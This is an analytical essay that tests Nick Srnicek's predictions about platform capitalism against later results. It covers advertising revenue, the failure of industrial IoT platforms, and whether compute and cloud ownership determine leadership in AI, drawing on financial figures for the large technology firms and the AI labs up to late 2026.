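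Advertisers' money has also moved into closed systems. Digiday reported that revenue at Google's Display Network, which places adverts on other companies' websites, was falling for a third year in 2025, while most growth was on the large platforms' own sites and apps. Srnicek thought Google could not become a closed system because it was the interface of the open web, but it owns YouTube, and its search page increasingly answers questions with AI, so users have less reason to leave.

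### Advertising income and direct payments

Srnicek called advertising "a precarious revenue stream" because advertisers cut spending in recessions, governments were starting to regulate data collection, and the use of ad-blocking software had grown by 96 per cent in 2015. Advertising had also been growing more slowly than the economy. He expected the platforms to turn to subscriptions, fees and rents instead, which would end many free services.

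The companies' annual results for 2025 show how far this went.

| Company | Revenue | Share from advertising | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | 73% (Google in early 2016: 89.0%) | $129 billion | 32% |
| Meta | $201 billion | 98% (Facebook in early 2016: 96.6%) | $83 billion | 41% |
| Amazon | $717 billion | 10% | $80 billion | 11% |

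Meta became slightly more dependent on advertising, while Alphabet became less dependent because its cloud and subscription businesses grew faster than its advertising. Alphabet's advertising revenue still rose from $79 billion in 2016 to $295 billion in 2025, so its shift was not the forced change that Srnicek described.

Contrary to his expectations, advertising as a whole also grew as a share of world output. WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026) put that share at its highest since the company's records began in 1999. Axios attributed this partly to better measurement of digital adverts' results and partly to millions of small businesses starting to advertise. Netflix and Amazon's Prime Video moved in the opposite direction from his forecast by adding advertising to services that had relied on subscriptions.

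Srnicek was closest to being right in 2022, when Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time, though the company recovered within a year. Apple had started requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Because the threat came from another platform that controlled the operating system, it fits his account of gatekeepers better than his list of dangers to advertising.

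Srnicek's remark that Amazon was "more the future than Google, Facebook, or Uber" was explicitly about profitability. Amazon earned far more than Uber, but Alphabet and Meta made larger operating profits on much less revenue. The remark makes more sense as a forecast about renting out infrastructure. In 2025, Amazon's cloud business supplied 18 per cent of its revenue and 57 per cent of its operating profit. But Amazon also became more like Google by building a large advertising business, which Srnicek thought was a weakness of Google's model.

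The convergence thesis also held up only in part. The giants compete in more markets than they did in 2016, but their businesses have not become very similar. Their attempts to enter one another's markets often failed. Google closed its social network to consumers in 2019, and the digital currency project that Facebook had started sold its assets in 2022. After ten years of such attempts, Meta still earns nearly all its money from advertising.

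### Predix and MindSphere

Srnicek's forecast for industrial platforms was more confident than most of the others. He wrote that the field was "almost certain to resolve into a series of enclosed spaces", with manufacturers locked into whichever system they chose. General Electric's Predix and Siemens's MindSphere both collected and analysed data from factory machines. He reported that Predix was bringing in $5 billion a year and cited a forecast that this would triple by 2020.

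In 2017 GE gave up plans to run Predix from its own data centres and turned to Amazon and Microsoft. At the end of 2018 it announced a separate company for its industrial software, which had annual revenue of only $1.2 billion. GE later split into three companies, and the one that inherited the software agreed in 2025 to sell the part used in factories for $600 million. Siemens kept MindSphere but renamed it Insights Hub in 2023, and it too runs on other companies' clouds.

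The likely reason is that network effects are weak in factories. A bottling plant gains little when a steelworks joins the same platform, and manufacturers are reluctant to share production data that might help a competitor. Many manufacturers find Siemens's control systems hard to replace, but that was true long before MindSphere. Srnicek noticed in 2016 that GE was using Amazon's cloud for its own needs.

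### How much of the economy platforms changed

Some critics think accounts like Srnicek's overstate the importance of platforms. In *Why Platform Capitalism is Not the Future of Work*, Azzellini, Greer and Umney (2022) put the share of workers who depend on platforms for their income at 0.5 to 5 per cent, varying by country and method. They describe Book a Tiger, a German cleaning platform that hired its cleaners as employees because it could not guarantee good work from freelancers. They argue that organisational problems like this keep platforms at the margins of many industries.

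The best reply is that employment is a poor measure of the power Srnicek was writing about. He noted himself that the American technology sector employed only about 2.5 per cent of the workforce. A shop that depends on Google and Meta to find customers employs no platform workers, but it has to pay what those companies charge. Azzellini and colleagues also cite a count of 209 failed competitors to the 43 largest listed platform companies. They treat this as a sign of weakness, but a market in which the winner takes nearly everything would also produce many failed competitors.

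The objection still applies outside a few markets. The world spends about $1.3 trillion a year on advertising, roughly 1 per cent of world output, so platforms could control all of it and still leave most of the economy untouched. Srnicek's broader claim depended on platforms becoming just as necessary in other industries. He was almost certain this would happen in manufacturing, but it did not.

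## Whether compute and cloud ownership decided the AI race

The cloud services that ended up running General Electric's and Siemens's factory software later became central to Srnicek's thinking about AI. He came to believe that power in AI depends on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, and that a few cloud companies own most of that capacity.

### From data to hardware

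In *Platform Capitalism*, Srnicek already described AI as a key area of competition between platforms, but he gave data more weight. By his June 2020 essay, he no longer treated data as the main cause of monopoly. In the April 2023 interview, he called the focus on hardware "one of the big shifts" in his thinking since the book. Data still mattered, he said, but the largest platforms all had immense amounts of it, and only they could also pay for the data centres.

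The 2020 essay explains how a lead in compute could grow. A company with more compute can train more accurate models and retrain them sooner when the world changes. It can also run more experiments, which matters because AI research relies largely on trial and error. Its researchers can test ideas at a scale smaller firms might not be able to afford for another decade.

Skilled people are scarce, and they go where the hardware and pay are better. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018. Free software attracts more of them, because students who learn on TensorFlow, Google's open-source toolkit for machine learning, already know Google's way of working when they look for jobs. Srnicek concluded that making data public would do little to curb monopoly, because smaller firms would still train their models on Amazon's servers.

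The essay came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so it was a real forecast. But Srnicek said much of the inspiration came from a newsletter by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. People inside the AI labs already believed that compute drove progress.

Srnicek has since come to see data as somewhat more important again. In The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, a 2026 podcast, he said that every developer now has the text of the internet, and that the advantage comes from specialised data, such as data on coding or mathematics, which developers use to improve a model after its initial training.

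### The four strategies in *Silicon Empires*

Srnicek divides the AI industry into four layers: hardware, infrastructure, models and applications. *AI interregnum* (Čerkez, 2026), a review in the journal Radical Philosophy, gives figures from the book. Nvidia has up to 92 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 64 per cent of the cloud market. The model layer is far more competitive, with as many as 96 organisations releasing their own models in 2023.

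Srnicek then describes four strategies for making money from AI, each with a main example.

| Strategy | Main example | How the company hopes to profit | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Amazon | Rents computing to everyone who builds or uses AI | Customers build their own data centres, or demand falls |
| Frontier | OpenAI | Stays ahead with a general model that other businesses build on | Competitors quickly match the model |
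| Conglomerate | Google | Owns every layer, from chips to products for particular industries | Specialist companies make better products |
| Open | Meta | Gives models away and uses the improvements that outsiders make | Training costs outgrow the savings |

The infrastructure strategy looks the safest, because the infrastructure's owner collects rent whichever product wins. Wray (2026) gives an example in *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, a review for the magazine Jacobin. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model comparable to ChatGPT, Microsoft's chief executive praised it, since cheaper AI means more AI running on Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI had much less reason to be pleased.

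Most companies use more than one of these strategies, as Čerkez notes, so a company's success rarely proves that any one of them works. Three claims in Srnicek's argument are easier to test. The first is that a company needs enormous compute to lead in AI. The second is that the owners of cloud platforms are in a position to control AI and profit from it. The third is that enormous compute is enough to lead, which he never quite says, though his account of a growing advantage comes close.

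### The price of entry

By Srnicek's figure, Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent $73.5 billion on capital expenditure in 2019. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put their plans for 2026 at $220 billion, about $170 billion and up to $205 billion:

220 + 170 + 205 = $595 billion

595 ÷ 73.5 ≈ 8.1 times as much

Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and an AI lab can rent hardware rather than build its own. But renting is now very expensive too. OpenAI intended to spend at least $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to *The OpenAI Bubble*, from industry critic Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At. That is about two-thirds of what the three giants together invested in 2019.

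Srnicek was less accurate about the pace of growth in training compute. He wrote that the compute used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, such an increase takes just over five years, so the figure describes the period up to about the end of 2017. In 2023 he repeated it for 2012 to 2019. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing four to five times a year, or doubling every five or six months. From mid-2020 to the end of 2026, Srnicek's rate would have multiplied training compute by about 8 million, and Epoch's by 8,000 to 35,000.

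Even at the slower rate, almost no one could afford to build the largest models. Srnicek cited estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, and more than $100 million for GPT-4. The largest labs now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

DeepSeek seemed to show a way round this barrier. In its technical report, the company said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

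The $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek showed that clever engineering can save a great deal of compute, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, not money.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to partly make up for a lack of compute. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation helps a company catch up cheaply, but someone else has to train the stronger model first, so it threatens the leading companies' profits more than their lead.

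The same is true of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 2026 podcast, Srnicek estimated that they were about six months behind closed models and thought the gap might widen, because training was becoming too expensive to give the results away. Meta and Alibaba had both kept their newest models closed. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, all Chinese, were still some months behind. Srnicek also pointed out that open-weight models limit what developers of closed models can charge, since customers can switch if prices rise too far.

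His claim that leading requires enormous compute has therefore held up well. But in *Silicon Empires* he also draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to argue that countries gain more from spreading a new technology through their economies than from inventing it first, and that China might overtake the United States as a result. If that is right, being six months behind or having less compute may do a country little harm.

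### The largest spenders and the best models

If compute were enough to win the AI race, the companies that spend the most on it should have the best models. In November 2026, Epoch AI found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of its index of model capabilities, with Google close behind. The spending figures below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Its own models in late 2026 |
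|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Behind the leaders |
| Alphabet (Google) | Up to $205 billion | Among the top three |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Behind; relies heavily on OpenAI's |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Behind the leaders |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Up to $88 billion | Behind the leaders |

Only one of the five companies has a leading model. The comparison is a little unfair to Srnicek, because Amazon and Microsoft rent much of their hardware to OpenAI and Anthropic. A fairer one would use the compute each company devotes to its own models, but the companies don't publish that. OpenAI, with its $50 billion budget, certainly used a lot of compute to win.

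Meta is a better test because it has no large cloud business and keeps most of its hardware for itself, although much of that hardware runs its advertising and video feeds. Its models did not take the lead, even though it also had the other advantages described in the 2020 essay. In 2025 it offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. PyTorch, the open-source toolkit that Meta created, had replaced TensorFlow as researchers' favourite years earlier.

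Google's history is further evidence that having more hardware does not guarantee a lead. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and it almost certainly had more hardware than OpenAI in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Talented people also leave large organisations, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

Anthropic is the most awkward case for Srnicek. In the podcast, he said it was short of compute and had to limit how much its customers could use. It also divided its work among Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so it could not tailor its models to one kind of hardware as Google can. Yet by November it was level with OpenAI and ahead of Google, which, by an estimate Srnicek had seen, owns more compute than anyone else.

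Srnicek responds to the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic by calling compute "just table stakes", the minimum a company needs to take part. This claim fits the evidence, but it is weaker than the one he made in 2020 because it explains why there are so few serious competitors without explaining which of them wins.

### Whether the cloud companies control the labs

Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist that it was "plain wrong" to think AI would overturn the technology giants, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on them. A lot of evidence supports his point about dependence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023, according to Čerkez. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI and $15 billion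 in Anthropic in 2026, according to a summary of Better Offline, Zitron's podcast.

Large companies can also absorb a start-up without buying it, which Srnicek calls "control without ownership". In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. The arrangement avoided an ordinary merger review, though regulators still looked into it.

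But investors don't always get control. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025 and had no voting rights. Microsoft once had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but gave up its remaining priority in the October 2025 agreement. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic's mix of chips may be inefficient, as Srnicek says, but it also means no single supplier can dictate terms. The labs depend on the cloud companies as a group much more than on any one of them.

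Cloud owners also depend on AI labs. Barclays analysts estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply 73 per cent of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, according to Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Demand Bubble*. A share that large would give the two companies bargaining power with Amazon.

The labs also pursue their own interests in politics. Srnicek describes a conflict over trade with China in which Nvidia and other infrastructure companies want open markets, while start-ups such as OpenAI want to restrict foreign access to American hardware. A reviewer in Public Seminar uses this conflict to explain why American policy on chip exports has been inconsistent, and takes the book to show that control of AI is "not settled". That interpretation is more cautious than Srnicek's remarks in the podcast and fits the evidence better.

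The cloud market has become only slightly more concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61 per cent of it in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) lists Amazon at 28 per cent, Microsoft at 20 and Google at 15 for the second quarter of 2026, which again totals 63 per cent.

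Google is gaining on Amazon in the cloud market. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported that Google's share had risen by three points in a year while Amazon's had fallen by three. Microsoft lost some share too.

Newcomers have also become large cloud providers. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years and joined the ten largest providers, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Haranas found Anthropic and SpaceX in the top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Srnicek expected cloud companies to extend their power into AI, and he was right about Google, but an AI lab has also become a cloud provider.

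### Where the profit has gone

So far the clearest winner is Nvidia, which rents out relatively little computing power itself. It made a net profit of about $120 billion in the financial year to January 2026. Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, made an operating profit of about $46 billion in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found a profit margin of 41 per cent for makers of chips and equipment and an operating margin of −59 per cent for companies that sell models and applications.

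Srnicek's emphasis on hardware fits these figures, but in 2023 he expected the cloud companies to benefit from hardware, and he mentioned the kind of chip Nvidia makes only as something they owned. He had noticed in 2020 that they were designing their own chips. Google has gone furthest, and by many accounts its chips now match Nvidia's on cost and performance. If the others follow, some of Nvidia's profit could move to the cloud companies.

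The labs' losses support the view that it is hard to make money from models. The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis (2026) argues that a start-up like DeepSeek can wipe out profits from models overnight, whereas rents from cloud platforms last. Srnicek similarly says that customers simply switch to whichever new model is best, because network effects don't yet tie them to one.

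Yet the labs' sales have grown very fast. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $14 billion in February 2026 and OpenAI's 2025 sales at about $20 billion. The writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined sales at $100 billion a year by July. Customers can switch easily, but they are evidently still willing to pay a lot for the best model.

Much of that revenue goes to the cloud companies as rent. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* that Google's cloud sales rose 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that Amazon's reached $46 billion in that quarter. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the same quarter, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, because their capital expenditure exceeded the cash from their operations. Microsoft was the only one of the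 four companies to avoid this.

Customers don't yet spend enough to justify this. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript: Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue*, the analyst Azeem Azhar put worldwide spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. The four companies plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026:

110 ÷ 740 ≈ 0.15, or about 15 cents of spending for each dollar of investment.

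The two sums don't have to match, because data centres last for years and also serve other customers. Spending on AI is also growing quickly. But some of the $110 billion is the labs' own spending on training, which investors partly fund.

Some of the giants' reported profit also depends on the labs. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia booked $69.2 billion of non-operating income in the first quarter of 2026, mostly paper gains, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). If OpenAI or Anthropic had to raise money at a lower valuation, companies that own shares in them would have to report losses.

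Wray's main criticism of *Silicon Empires* concerns this weak demand. He thinks Srnicek neglects the state of the wider economy, and cites the economist Michael Roberts, who argues that many firms have survived since 2008 only on cheap credit and cannot afford to invest heavily in AI. The objection is reasonable because cloud rents depend on ordinary businesses buying AI products. Srnicek partly agrees. In the podcast, he expected AI to spread through the economy more slowly than many in the industry do, and he doubted that companies would build all the planned data centres.

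On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because investors were nervous about the spending plans and partly because the chipmaker Intel gave a poor forecast. An index of chip companies' shares fell by about a quarter over October and November.

Srnicek expects the giants to survive any such crisis, and thinks a slump in AI would probably be short because none of them would want to give up an early lead. Microsoft made nearly $134 billion of profit in its latest financial year, so it could keep building for some time even if share prices fell. His forecast would face a harder test if investors stopped funding OpenAI and Anthropic, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google would then lose the customers who supply most of their AI revenue.
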